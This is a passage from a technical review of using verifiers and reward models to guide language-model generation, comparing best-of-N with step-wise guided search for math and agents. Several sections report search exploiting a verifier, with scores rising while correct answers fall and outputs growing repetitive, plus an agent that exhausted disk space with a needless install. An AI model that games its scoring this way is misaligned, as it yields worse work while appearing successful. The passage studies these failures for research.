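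The PRISM paper traces false positives partly to the training data. In the labels of Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, so a model trained on each step separately learns to accept too many steps. PRISM instead trains on pairs of next steps for the same prefix, one right and one wrong. It creates more wrong steps by presenting a later step from the same solution too early, such as the final root of an equation before the simplification that leads to it.

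PRISM reduced the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBENCH from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised its false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. The value of this trade depends on whether false positives are worse than false negatives.

Agrawal and colleagues prove a version of the claim for best-of-N with a verifier that only accepts or rejects. False positives set a ceiling on accuracy however large N becomes, such as the 53.1% for verifier B in the four-step example. With false negatives alone, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. When a verifier makes both kinds of error, false negatives lower the ceiling further. If half of the solutions are correct, the change in PRISM's two error rates raises the ceiling from 58.0% to 64.9%, but it would have reached 67.0% if the false-negative rate had stayed the same.

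The proof doesn't cover guided search, but the earlier four-step example can test the claim there. The generator gets each step right with probability 0.7. Verifier B accepts every right step and 40% of the wrong ones. A new verifier, D, rejects every wrong step and 40% of the right ones. If a verifier rejects all the candidates, the choice is random.

| Verifier | Offline, 4 solutions | Online, 4 candidates per step |
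|---|---|---|
| B, false positives only | 48.3% | 52.9% |
| D, false negatives only | 30.9% | 78.6% |

As Agrawal and colleagues say, false positives do far more harm than false negatives online. Offline, false negatives do more harm. D accepts a complete solution only if it accepts all four steps, so it accepts just 13% of correct solutions. When D guides generation online, it needs to accept only one of the four candidates at each step. Agrawal and colleagues' theorem still holds for large N, but even with 16 solutions, D reaches 52.7% offline, against 53.1% for B.

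D's advantage depends on its errors being random. Suppose a verifier rejects every right next step because the method is unusual, and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. A right step can then win only if the verifier rejects all the candidates. The search picks a right step 48% of the time with 4 candidates and only 10% with 16, compared with 70% for a random choice. In Joo and Klabjan's account of the risks, which differs from that of Agrawal and colleagues, a false negative can remove a promising branch for good, while a false positive may only waste computation.

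False positive and false negative rates don't fully describe a verifier that outputs a number, because they depend on a threshold for acceptance, and beam search only compares scores with one another. Lowering every score by the same amount would reduce false positives and increase false negatives without changing which candidates beam search keeps. On PRMBENCH, PRISM had a better trade-off between the two errors across thresholds, which a uniform shift can't produce. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, it found the first error in 72.6% of faulty solutions, up from 67.0%, but passed only 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.1%. The score combining these two rates barely changed, so the model mostly became stricter on these problems.

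PRISM improved accuracy by up to 22% in guided search and up to 33% in best-of-N. These results support the training method, but they don't establish that false positives matter more for guidance, because the training changed both the error rates and the order of the scores. A direct test would be to add false positives to one copy of a verifier and the same amount of false negatives to another, then use each copy in both guided search and best-of-N.

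### Scores that rise while accuracy falls

When a search exploits its verifier, its candidates' scores typically keep rising while fewer of its answers are correct. Zhang, Shan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used verifiers to train a generator, which is another way of optimizing against a score. With the standard process reward model and PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became long and extremely repetitive.

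The top score rises with the number of candidates even when selection works well, so a rising score alone doesn't show that selection is failing. To detect failure, an evaluator needs problems with known answers and a plot of the selected answers' average score and accuracy at several budgets. Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 biology questions that a single sample had answered correctly and a beam search of width 4 had answered wrongly. The wrong answers consistently scored higher. This is weaker evidence than a plot covering all the problems, because a wide search returns high-scoring answers whether they are right or wrong.

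The verifier's scores can also fall along with the quality of the result. In the robot experiments, harder search with the synthetic drawer labels raised the verifier's estimate of the executed behaviour while the true return fell. On plate-slide, and with the human labels, the estimate fell too. Bakshi and Bose think the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at the time but lost their apparent advantage when it planned again. In a language-model search, it would suggest the same problem if a prefix's score regularly dropped as the generator continued it without selection. But if only the final scores are recorded, falling accuracy may be the only visible sign.

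## Choosing actions for agents that change their environment

An *agent* is a language model that also acts on something outside its text, such as a computer, a website or a robot. After each command, click or movement, it reads the result and chooses its next action. Each action can change the conditions for all later ones, whereas discarding a step in a search over math solutions loses only some text. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, describe an agent that had to run a small image-recognition program. In a failed run, it used up the disk space by installing a large software package it didn't need.

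### Judging an action before its effect

When a command would change the agent's environment, a verifier has to judge it before anyone sees its effect. A verifier can check the step "3 × $40 = $120" from the step alone, but an installation command doesn't show how much disk space is left, so the verifier must infer the effect from the earlier commands and their output.

Some environments can't be copied, which rules out the obvious remedy of trying each candidate on a copy. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as *non-serializable* if no program can save its state at an arbitrary moment and restore it later. Its main example is the Docker container, an isolated workspace in which many coding agents run. Existing software for saving running containers doesn't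 reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes.

Another way to recreate a state is to replay all the earlier commands in a new container. This can be slow if the commands include compiling or testing, and the resulting state may differ from the original because some commands depend on the clock or on outside systems. Replay is easier to justify for collecting training data. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) replays candidate actions to record how the environment responds and uses the results to train a verifier.

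If the environment's state can't be copied, online selection can keep only one prefix (b = 1). The generator proposes several actions, the verifier picks one, and only that one runs. Beam search, lookahead and the depth diagnostic described earlier won't work, because they continue from the same state more than once.

Offline selection doesn't require copying the environment, because each run starts in a fresh one, but N candidates require N complete runs. Separate environments also limit the damage from a bad command to one run. Suppose each command has a 3% chance of permanently ruining the environment. A run of 20 commands then survives 54% of the time, and at least one of three separate runs survives 90% of the time. An online verifier that cut the risk per command to 1% would raise the survival rate of a single run to 82%. But offline selection works only if someone can reset the environment.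 An agent that emails customers, for example, can't unsend the emails from the runs that weren't selected.

### One critic for actions and complete runs

Zainullina and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius used the same value model, which they call a critic, in both roles. It has 70 billion parameters and estimates how likely a run is to succeed if the agent takes a given action. It learned from 80,000 runs in which successive versions of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B tried to resolve real issues in software projects. The main test used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests determine whether the agent's code changes fix a reported issue.

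| Use of the critic | Qwen agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Best of 4 actions at every step | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 complete runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Best of 10 complete runs | 37.6% | – |
| Both, with 5 runs | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, with 10 runs | 44.1% | – |

For the Qwen agent, choosing among four actions per step worked as well as choosing among five complete runs. The GPT-4o agent did 4.8 points better with complete runs, but that is a difference of only two or three problems. If the difference is real, it may be because none of the critic's training runs came from GPT-4o. As with math prefixes, the value of an unfinished run depends on which agent finishes it. Zainullina and colleagues named the agent in the critic's prompt to account for this, but the name can't help much if the critic wasn't trained on runs from that agent.

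The two methods also use resources differently. In a run of 30 steps, the online method generates 120 actions and calls the critic 120 times but executes only 30 actions, so it suits slow environments. The offline method, with five complete runs of that length, generates and executes 150 actions but calls the critic only five times, so it suits critics that take a lot of compute.

The discount in the critic's training target affected how the agent behaved. Value models for agents often multiply the value of success by a factor γ for each step before it occurs, so with γ = 0.9, success ten steps away counts about 35% as much as immediate success. Heavier discounting produced shorter runs and fewer solved problems. The agent tended to skip useful steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests, which delay success but make it more likely.

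The search also exploited the critic to some extent. Zainullina and colleagues found that failing runs received higher average scores when the critic had chosen their actions than when it hadn't. Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, a post from the company, shows the average score of failing runs rising as the guided agent works. (The company calls this method "lookahead search", but it scores each action without completing the run.)

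Part of the rise would occur without exploitation, because selection itself raises the average score and scores can also rise in ordinary runs that fail. When Kwok and colleagues had a language model score terminal runs after each step, the rank correlation between score and step number was 0.848 in successful runs and 0.769 in failed ones. Comparing guided and unguided failures therefore provides stronger evidence of exploitation than the rise alone.

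The agent still solved more problems with guidance, so exploitation reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it. The benefit stopped growing at eight candidates per step. Zainullina and colleagues expect that a critic trained on runs from its own search could benefit from more candidates, but Nebius notes that repeatedly searching and retraining is expensive.

### Eight candidate commands per step

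In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and varied the verifier. Their main agent, TMAX-9B, is a 9-billion-parameter model trained to work in a computer terminal. Mid-Harness sits between the agent and the *harness*, the program that executes its commands. At each step, it collects several candidate commands from the agent, has a verifier pick one, and passes only that one to the harness. The verifier receives the task, the earlier commands with their output, and the candidates, but not the agent's reasoning.

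The test set, TerminalBench-Lite, had 98 tasks in areas such as software engineering, data processing and security. The agent attempted each task three times and solved 50.00% without selection. The table shows its success rate with selection.

| Verifier | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, picks from a list | 49.32% | 51.02% |
| TMAX-9B, scores each candidate separately | 52.72% | 52.38% |
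| TMAX-9B, compares pairs | 54.42% | 54.76% |
| Distilled TMAX-9B, compares pairs | 55.44% | 57.14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, picks from a list | 64.63% | 68.03% |

Kang and colleagues made the distilled verifier by fine-tuning a copy of TMAX-9B on about 117,000 comparisons written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. They did not change the model that proposed the commands.

When both models picked from a list of eight commands, GPT-5.6 Sol beat TMAX-9B by 17 points. The agent often proposed good commands but couldn't recognise them. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier, a single run solved nearly as many tasks as the 69.39% that the unguided agent solved at least once in three runs.

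This result doesn't show that a 9B model could learn to verify equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol can probably solve many of these tasks itself, and choosing among eight candidates at every step lets it steer the agent.

The smaller gains are less certain. When TMAX-9B picked from a list of eight, the agent had only three more successes in 294 runs than it did unguided. Comparing pairs gained 4.8 points (95% interval −0.7 to 10.2), and the distilled verifier gained 7.1 points (95% interval 1.4 to 12.9).

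Selection with the same 9B agent also helped on other benchmarks. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, comparing pairs raised the success rate from 21.7% to 27.3%, and distilling the verifier brought no further gain. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose only from 46.7% to 48.0%, or to 48.7% with the distilled verifier.

### Which commands the verifier misjudges

Nobody had labelled the right command for each step, so Kang and colleagues measured how often TMAX-9B and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the same candidate. They used stored runs on 21 tasks that were not in the distillation data. The two models ranked the same candidate first in 38.5% of states before distillation and 57.8% after. Each state had about six distinct candidates, so random choices would match roughly one time in six.

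Distillation improved the verifier's agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of a run, but the distilled verifier still agreed less often in later stages, in 54.1% of states at turns 17 to 32 compared with 68.1% at turns 1 to 4. In math, by contrast, verifiers' scores were least informative early on. The patterns may differ because predicting an outcome and choosing the next action are different tasks. Zainullina and colleagues' critic also became better at telling successful runs from failing ones as the runs progressed. But the right next command late in a run depends on many earlier ones, so choosing it may become harder even as the outcome becomes clearer.

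GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, reviewed the disagreements and marked those in which TMAX-9B was clearly wrong. Distillation reduced the number of these clear errors from 3,328 to 1,810. In 67.4% of the remaining errors, the verifier had misjudged what a command would do or whether it could run as intended.

In one of these cases, the agent had to leave a web server running on port 9090. One candidate command killed every process whose command line contained "9090" or "main.go", then started the server. Its own command line contained both strings, so it could kill itself before starting the server. The distilled verifier flagged the process search as too broad but still scored this command 7 and the alternative 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored them 2 and 9.

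A verifier can also undervalue commands that only gather information. In a run with the larger TMAX-27B, the instructions contradicted their own worked example. Some candidates would have investigated the conflict, but the verifier chose one that rewrote the program based on a guess. The result passed 11 of 12 tests, which counts as a failure. The verifier's prompt probably contributed, because it recommended actions that change the state over ones that only produce more observations. Inspection may be most useful when the verifier is most uncertain about the next action, but a score for visible progress doesn't measure that usefulness.

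### The cost of verification

With eight candidates, Mid-Harness makes 22 to 25 pairwise comparisons per step, using a tournament that Kwok and colleagues designed for complete runs. The verifier writes an average of 125,700 tokens per run this way, compared with 7,000 when it scores candidates separately and 600 when it picks from a list.

The verifier's written reasoning doesn't always justify the extra tokens. When the distilled 9B verifier answered only "A" or "B", the success rate rose to 59.18% and total token use fell by 24%. But with four candidates, or with 4B and 27B models, short answers gave lower success rates than written reasoning did. Asking the distilled verifier for five written responses per pair also lowered the success rate, to 53.40%, and produced nearly five times as much output.

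Kang and colleagues used public token prices for a similar 9B model to compare these costs with the cost of selecting among complete runs. The distilled verifier matched best-of-5 over complete runs, at 57.14%, for about a third of the estimated cost. The estimate includes the generator and the verifier but not the cost of running environments, and best-of-5 needs five of them.

They also combined the two roles. The next table shows success rates for three agent sizes. The verifier is the same model as the agent in both roles unless it is marked as distilled.

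| Selection | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.78% | 50.00% | 71.09% |
| Best of 3 runs | 34.69% | 55.10% | 73.47% |
| Best of 8 actions per step | 41.50% | 54.76% | 73.13% |
| Both | 39.80% | 61.22% | 77.55% |
| Both, distilled action verifier | 46.94% | 66.33% | 80.61% |

The 9B and 27B models were about equally useful as verifiers online and offline. The 4B model seems to have helped only online, but its offline loss was just four of the 98 tasks, so chance could explain it.

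For the 9B agent, the gains from the two roles added up. Choosing among three ordinary runs achieved 26% of the improvement possible with a perfect choice, and choosing among three runs guided by the distilled verifier achieved 50%. The combination with the distilled verifier solved 66.33% of tasks at about $0.80 per task, while best-of-7 over ordinary runs solved 59.18% and cost more. Another combination, in which the agent retried each task with a summary of its first guided run, solved 60.20% at about $0.40 per task, less than half the cost of best-of-7.

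### Why best-of-N won on another benchmark

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) seems to contradict these results, because plain best-of-N scored highest. The agents used GPT-4.1 to answer 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web and reading files. A single run answered 55.8% correctly. With four candidates, best-of-N reached 63.0%, choosing an action at each step reached 58.8%, and beam search with two prefixes reached 57.0%. A variant that split the beam into separate subtrees did no better than a single run.

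Best-of-N leads step-by-step selection by seven questions (104 to 97), or 4.2 percentage points. If the two methods' results differed on a fifth of the questions, the standard error would be 3.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. But even if the lead is real, the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. The table shows the gain over a single run, in percentage points. The agent's own model was the verifier in the TMAX-9B tests, and probably in the GPT-4.1 tests too.

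| Agent and benchmark | Among complete runs | Actions, from a list | Actions, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GAIA | +7.3 (4 runs) | +3.0 (4 candidates) | – |
| TMAX-9B, TerminalBench-Lite | +5.1 (3 runs) | −0.7 (4), +1.0 (8) | +4.4 (4), +4.8 (8) |

In both studies, selecting among complete runs improved results more than having a verifier pick actions from a list. With the agent's own model as the verifier, Mid-Harness reached about the same success rate as best-of-3 only when that model compared actions in pairs. Its success rate was then 54.76% with written reasoning and 56.12% when the model answered only "A" or "B", against 55.10% for best-of-3. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as either a teacher or the verifier raised the success rate further. The GAIA experiments tested neither pairwise comparison nor a stronger verifier, so the choice of verifier explains most of the apparent contradiction.

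Budgets also explain part of the difference. Both methods had a width of four on GAIA, but four complete runs execute every step four times and require the model to process four separate histories. Choosing among four actions executes each step once, and the candidates share one history. Kang and colleagues counted these savings in favor of action selection, while the GAIA comparison measured only accuracy. On accuracy alone, best-of-7 also beat the distilled verifier on TerminalBench-Lite, by 2 points.

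The tasks probably matter too, though neither study tested this. Reading a web page rarely changes it, so a poor action on GAIA mostly wastes a step, while a poor terminal command can spoil the rest of the run. A GAIA run also ends in a short answer that a verifier can easily compare with others. The verifier in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), for example, chooses among search runs by their final answers but has to compare complete runs on Terminal-Bench. Both differences favour offline selection on GAIA. Measuring the effect of tasks would require running the same agent and verifier on both benchmarks.

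### A critic trained on its own choices

Online selection has also worked in robotics, where preference-trained scorers had failed under harder search. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms that had to pick up household objects. A pretrained model, which succeeded about 30% of the time on its own, proposed N short sequences of movements. A learned critic chose one sequence, the robot carried out the first five movements in it, and the process repeated.

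Korniak and colleagues varied N from 2 to 32 on four tasks, using critics that were each trained for a single task. Average success was highest with 32 candidates, but only marginally higher than with 8 or 16. A decision took 146 milliseconds with one candidate, 233 with 8 and 511 with 32, so they suggest 8 for a real robot.

The critic learned from runs it had guided. In each of ten rounds, the robot made 20 attempts per task while the critic chose among 32 candidates at every decision. The critic then trained on both successful and failed attempts. Each step without success counted as −1, so reaching the goal sooner gave a higher score.

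This training avoids two problems from the earlier sections. First, if the critic overrated a movement, the robot tried it, and the disappointing result entered the training data. Second, the scores reflected how attempts went when selection continued, whereas most value models in math learn from unguided completions. Korniak and colleagues also trained several copies of the critic and used the lowest score, which penalises movements that only some copies rate highly.

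A further experiment on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, suggests that spreading a fixed amount of data and training over several rounds works better than collecting all the data first and training once. The trend was slight and levelled off as the rounds became more frequent. Overall results were weaker on LIBERO, and a critic trained on 64 of these more varied tasks barely improved on the unguided robot.

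How well a critic works also depends on the range of tasks it was trained on. On the household benchmark, critics trained on one task made the robot perform worse with unfamiliar objects, while a critic trained on 144 tasks made it perform better. Ten rounds of 20 attempts on each of 144 tasks add up to 28,800 attempts. A simulator can run that many, but on a physical robot each attempt would take real time and could break something.

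## Changing the verifier or the search

A verifier can guide generation badly because its scores mean little on prefixes, because the search cannot undo a wrong choice, or because nobody has trained a step-level verifier for the task. These problems have different remedies, most of which require new training or extra computation. The remedies are therefore worthwhile only if they work better than using the existing verifier offline.

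### Scoring a prefix by its best continuation

Training on prefixes, BiRM's combined score and lookahead all aim to make prefix scores more meaningful. Rashid and colleagues chose another target: a prefix should score as high as the best finished response that begins with it. Nobody can search all the continuations, so they train the model to meet a condition that involves only the next token:

```
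V(prefix) = max over next tokens of V(prefix + token)
```

If this holds at every length, the best response's score passes back, one token at a time, to each of its prefixes. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, no other prefix then scores higher than a prefix of the best response.

Training for the new model, FaRMA, alternates between two losses. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of finished responses. The second is the squared gap between a prefix's score and the highest score among its one-token extensions. To find that maximum, an ordinary reward model would have to run once for each token in the vocabulary. FaRMA scores all possible next tokens in one run, just as a language model outputs all their probabilities.

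This also makes guidance faster. FaRMA took 5 minutes to guide 100 summaries of forum posts, while the earlier method of training on prefixes took 31. The average reward for the summaries rose from 1.56 to 2.05, a gain of about two standard errors. On dialogue it rose from 1.63 to 1.80, which could be noise. The experiments didn't include best-of-N, so they don't show how the change affects offline selection.

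The target suits summaries, which vary in quality, better than math problems with one right answer, where the generator could still correct almost any prefix. In the shoe-shop problem, the wrong opening "The coupon takes $10 off the bill" can still lead to $144, so its best continuation is as good as that of a correct opening. Taking the maximum over inexact scores also favours tokens whose scores are too high, and training passes that error back to shorter prefixes.

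### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) train *process advantage verifiers*, which score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. In their example, a beam holds two prefixes with success rates of 60% and 30%, and the generator writes three possible next steps for each.

| Prefix | Success rate after each next step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
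| First, 60% | 55%, 50%, 70% | −5, −10, +10 |
| Second, 30% | 50%, 35%, 25% | +20, +5, −5 |

A search that keeps the two candidates with the highest success rates keeps those at 70% and 55%. Both extend the first prefix, even though the step to 55% lowered its success rate from 60%. If the score is instead the success rate plus the change in that rate, the step that raised the second prefix from 30% to 50% scores 70 (50 + 20) and beats the step to 55%, which scores 50 (55 − 5).

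Keeping the second prefix can be worse. If the generator completes each kept prefix once and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 86.5% with the first choice and 85.0% with the second. Rewarding progress helps if prefixes with the same opening tend to fail together, or if later guidance can build on the improvement.

The full method measures the change with a second model, the *prover*. The search adds the change in the prover's success rate, times a weight, to the generator's own estimated success rate. A prover that nearly always fails, or nearly always succeeds, shows little change after any step. One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to let the generator make K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. This table shows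 how many points of progress three useful steps would earn:

| Generator's success rate before and after the step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 20.1 |
| 5%, 10% | 5.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| 30%, 50% | 20.0 | 17.8 | 0.0 |

With K = 32, the prover almost always succeeds from a prefix with a 30% success rate, so the step that raises this rate to 50% gets almost no reward. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter generator, K = 4 gave better results than 2, 8, 16 or 32. When Setlur and colleagues used separate models as provers, a 27-billion-parameter generator gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one of its own size.

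Scoring a step by how much it changes the prover's success rate also avoids overrating steps that make no progress when the prover is strong. A strong prover can solve a problem after a step that only restates the question, so its success rate after that step is high even though the step barely changes it.

On MATH problems, beam search with this score was 8% to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. The search extended each prefix three times, so at the same N it generated about three times as much text. Setlur and colleagues count this extra text when they compare compute. They estimate that best-of-128 uses 1.5 to 10 times as much compute as the search needs to reach the same accuracy, with different figures in different parts of the paper.

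The same verifier also improved offline selection. With the 9-billion-parameter generator, it beat the outcome reward model by about 4% when both ranked 128 finished solutions. The gain in search was about 10%, so more than half of that gain seems to come from guiding generation. The main drawback is the computation needed for training, since the labels come from counted completions.

### Tying step scores to the final answer

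Conditional reward modeling (CRM), which held up well in large beam searches, estimates the risk that each step ruins the solution. For step t, the model predicts hₜ, the probability that this step puts the correct answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has. The score of a prefix is the probability that nothing has gone wrong yet:

```
S(t) = (1 − h1) · (1 − h2) · … · (1 − ht)
```

If three steps carry risks of 2%, 30% and 5%, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.69 and then to 0.65.

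This resembles the product rule for combining step scores, but Zhang and colleagues trained CRM by fitting the product itself to the final result. Training raises the final S for correct solutions. For wrong ones, it lowers the final S and raises the probability that the first error occurs at the labelled step.

The error labels greatly improved accuracy. Best-of-128 solved 38.2% of MATH-500 without them, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 56.6% with all of them.

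S(t) can never rise, so a prefix can't regain its score after the generator corrects a mistake. S(t) also doesn't account for the difficulty of the remaining steps, so it predicts success only for finished solutions.

The beam search results directly compare the two roles. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of candidates N and varied b, the number of prefixes that the search keeps. When b equals N, the search discards nothing before the end, so it is the same as best-of-N. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with N = 20, averaged over three runs. The generator was Qwen2.5-3B, and all five verifiers were built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

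| Verifier | b = 20 (best-of-20) | b = 10 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 53.9% | 56.8% | 55.0% |
| Process reward model | 55.7% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| PQM | 57.0% | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| IPRM | 47.7% | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| CRM | 55.4% | 59.8% | 61.0% |

CRM came third offline and first online, although the generator, problems and number of candidates were the same. PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a solution, led CRM by 1.6 points offline but trailed it by 3.5 points online at b = 5.

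The pattern also mostly held with 4, 8 and 20 candidates. Across MATH-500 and a set of Chinese exam problems, PQM led all six offline comparisons, and CRM led five of the six online comparisons when the search kept a quarter of the candidates. With 7-billion-parameter verifiers, the offline results were mixed, but CRM led all six online comparisons by 2.2 to 3.9 points. With Llama models, neither verifier had a clear lead offline or online.

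PQM's offline leads are too small to establish a full reversal. But CRM's advantage with the Qwen models appears mainly when it guides generation, so an offline test would have shown little of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that PQM's training doesn't put scores from different solutions on a common scale. That can't fully explain the difference between the two settings, because offline selection also compares different solutions, and PQM did well there.

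CRM needs only one score per step, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary process reward model. It does require retraining and labelling the first errors.

### Letting the search go back

A better verifier will still make some mistakes, and beam search can't recover a prefix it has discarded. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that can remove steps as well as add them. It treats generation as a random walk on a tree. The empty output is the root, each branch adds a step, and the finished outputs are the leaves.

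```
start with the empty output
repeat:
    with probability 1/2, stay in place
    otherwise draw one move, in proportion to these weights:
        add step s:             P(s) · V(prefix + s)
        remove the last step:   V(prefix)
```

P(s) is the generator's probability of the step, and V is the verifier's score. The walk can only add a step to an empty output and can only remove one from a finished output. It stays in place half the time so that it settles into a stable long-run pattern.

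The earlier example with the letters a, b and c, where any output containing a c is wrong, shows why this helps. Suppose each output is two letters long, and the verifier scores finished outputs perfectly but overrates the prefix "a" by 10%.

| | Prefix a | Prefix b |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| Weight of entering it from the empty output | 0.244 | 0.222 |
| Weight of adding an a or a b | 0.333 each | 0.333 each |
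| Weight of removing the letter | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| Chance that the next move is a removal | 52.4% | 50.0% |

A search that only adds letters starts 52.4% of its outputs with *a*. VGB also enters prefix *a* more often than prefix *b*, but it backtracks from *a* more often. In the long run these effects cancel exactly, and the walk visits all four correct outputs equally often.

The same cancellation occurs at every depth. Overrating a prefix by 10% raises the weight of entering it and the weight of backing out of it by the same 10%. The walk crosses that branch more often in both directions, but how often it visits a finished output, relative to the others, still depends only on the generator's probability for that output and the output's final score. Errors in scoring prefixes therefore can't build up with length as they did in the 10,000-letter example.

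The errors make the search slower instead. For outputs of H steps, the number of moves in the proof grows with H², and larger errors in the scores increase it further. The walk may also stop on an unfinished output, so the total grows with H³, although a known modification reduces this to H². For 20 steps, H² is 400, while a search that never goes back makes 20 moves.

The exact result also requires perfect scores on finished outputs, such as those from unit tests. If the final scores contain errors too, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. VGB still produces most of the outputs that the ideal search would, and their probabilities are too low by at most a factor proportional to H. They suggest running VGB several times and choosing among the results with best-of-N.

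Their experiments stop the walk at the first finished output, which saves time but brings back some bias. In the two-letter example, 51.2% of outputs would then begin with "a".

The tests were small:

- With a trained verifier on the a, b and c task, VGB's outputs were closer to the correct distribution than those of a search that never went back. Its advantage grew with length.
- A small language model trained from scratch completed strings of 32 brackets. No setting of two step-by-step methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, with about the same number of calls to the generator.
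- A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 without backtracking, a difference of about two standard errors. The variety of the test cases was about the same.
- The same model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, found VGB's sentences more coherent over a wide range of settings.

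None of these tasks involves a long math solution, and the gains mostly required extra computation. VGB also can't help an agent whose commands have made changes to its environment that no program can undo.

### Choosing less often

A simpler way to limit irreversible errors is to make fewer selections, since each one is another chance to lose every good prefix.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the generator write blocks of 4,096 tokens between selections in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their generators are reasoning models, which write very long solutions and often correct themselves, so a solution with an error inside a block may still reach a correct answer. Scoring each block only at its end takes less than 1% of the compute used for generation.

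They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model without dividing solutions into steps. For each of about 45,000 problems, they sampled 14 solutions from models of four sizes. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model complete it from each point. After filtering, this gave 2.5 million labelled examples.

The next table compares guidance with offline selection for four verifiers. Both methods had a budget of 256 solutions and ended with a vote weighted by the verifier's scores, so only the guidance differed. The generator had 1.5 billion parameters, and the test covered four math competitions with 30 problems each.

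| Verifier | Offline weighted vote | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| New value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Preference-trained reward model, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| None: majority vote | 39.7% | – |

Guidance helped all four verifiers, but even the largest gain, 2.5 points, is only three problems out of 120. The two verifiers trained on data from these reasoning models gained the most. The preference-trained model and Math-Shepherd swap ranks between the columns, but they differ by less than a point in each, which is well within the noise.

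The value model was trained on the smallest generator's completions and seemed less useful for the largest. Guided search beat a majority vote by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter generator but by only 1.4 with a 14-billion-parameter generator, although the larger generator also had half the budget. On one of the four competitions, guidance lowered the larger generator's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%.

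### Using a larger model when no step verifier exists

All of these methods need a verifier that can score prefixes. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, use an ordinary larger language model instead, with no additional training. The small model writes k candidate chunks of equal length, and the larger model calculates how probable each chunk is. The search keeps one chunk and repeats. In the version that worked best, the score is a difference:

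```
score = average log-probability of the chunk's tokens under the larger model
      − average log-probability of the same tokens under the small model
```

This score favours text to which the larger model assigns a higher probability than the small model does. The generator's own perplexity guided beam search poorly in Dalal and colleagues' experiments. By contrast, this score uses information from a second, more capable model and covers only the new text.

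The chunks have equal length because the larger model gave higher average probabilities to longer reasoning steps. Chunks of 10 or 20 tokens generally worked well, but accuracy dropped at 100 tokens. Value-Guided Search, in contrast, worked well with chunks of 4,096 tokens. The best interval between selections therefore depends on the generator and the score, and needs tuning for each combination.

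The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32 candidates. The larger model is Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one answer | 55.6% | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Majority vote of 32 | 79.7% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| Best-of-32 by the larger model's probability | 80.7% | 52.6% | 21.3% |
| Search guided by the same probability | 90.4% | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| Search guided by the difference | 92.5% | 68.8% | 39.0% |
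| Search guided by a 72B process reward model | 92.3% | 69.8% | 32.4% |
| Larger model, one answer | 94.8% | 78.0% | 50.0% |

The larger model's probability guides generation well, but as an offline score on MATH it does worse than a majority vote, so an offline test would have led a user to reject it. Chegini and Feizi conclude that the problem with best-of-N is that it selects only after the small model has already gone wrong. Best-of-N may also suffer from length bias, because it compares finished solutions of different lengths rather than chunks of equal length.

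The last row shows that the 32B model solves 78.0% of the MATH problems when it answers directly, compared with 63.2% for guided search. It also did better on the two smaller competition sets. With eight candidates, guided search requires the 32B model to read eight tokens for every token the search keeps. Counting both models and the longer solutions, guided search on MATH takes about 11 times as much computation as one answer from the 32B model. The difference in waiting time would be smaller, because reading text in parallel is faster than writing it.

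With a 7B generator and a 72B guide, the search averaged 63.7% over five problem sets, nearly matching the larger model's 64.1%. But with 16 candidates, it used roughly 18 times as much computation per token of the answer as the larger model alone. For anyone who can run the larger model, having it answer directly is therefore the better first option.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

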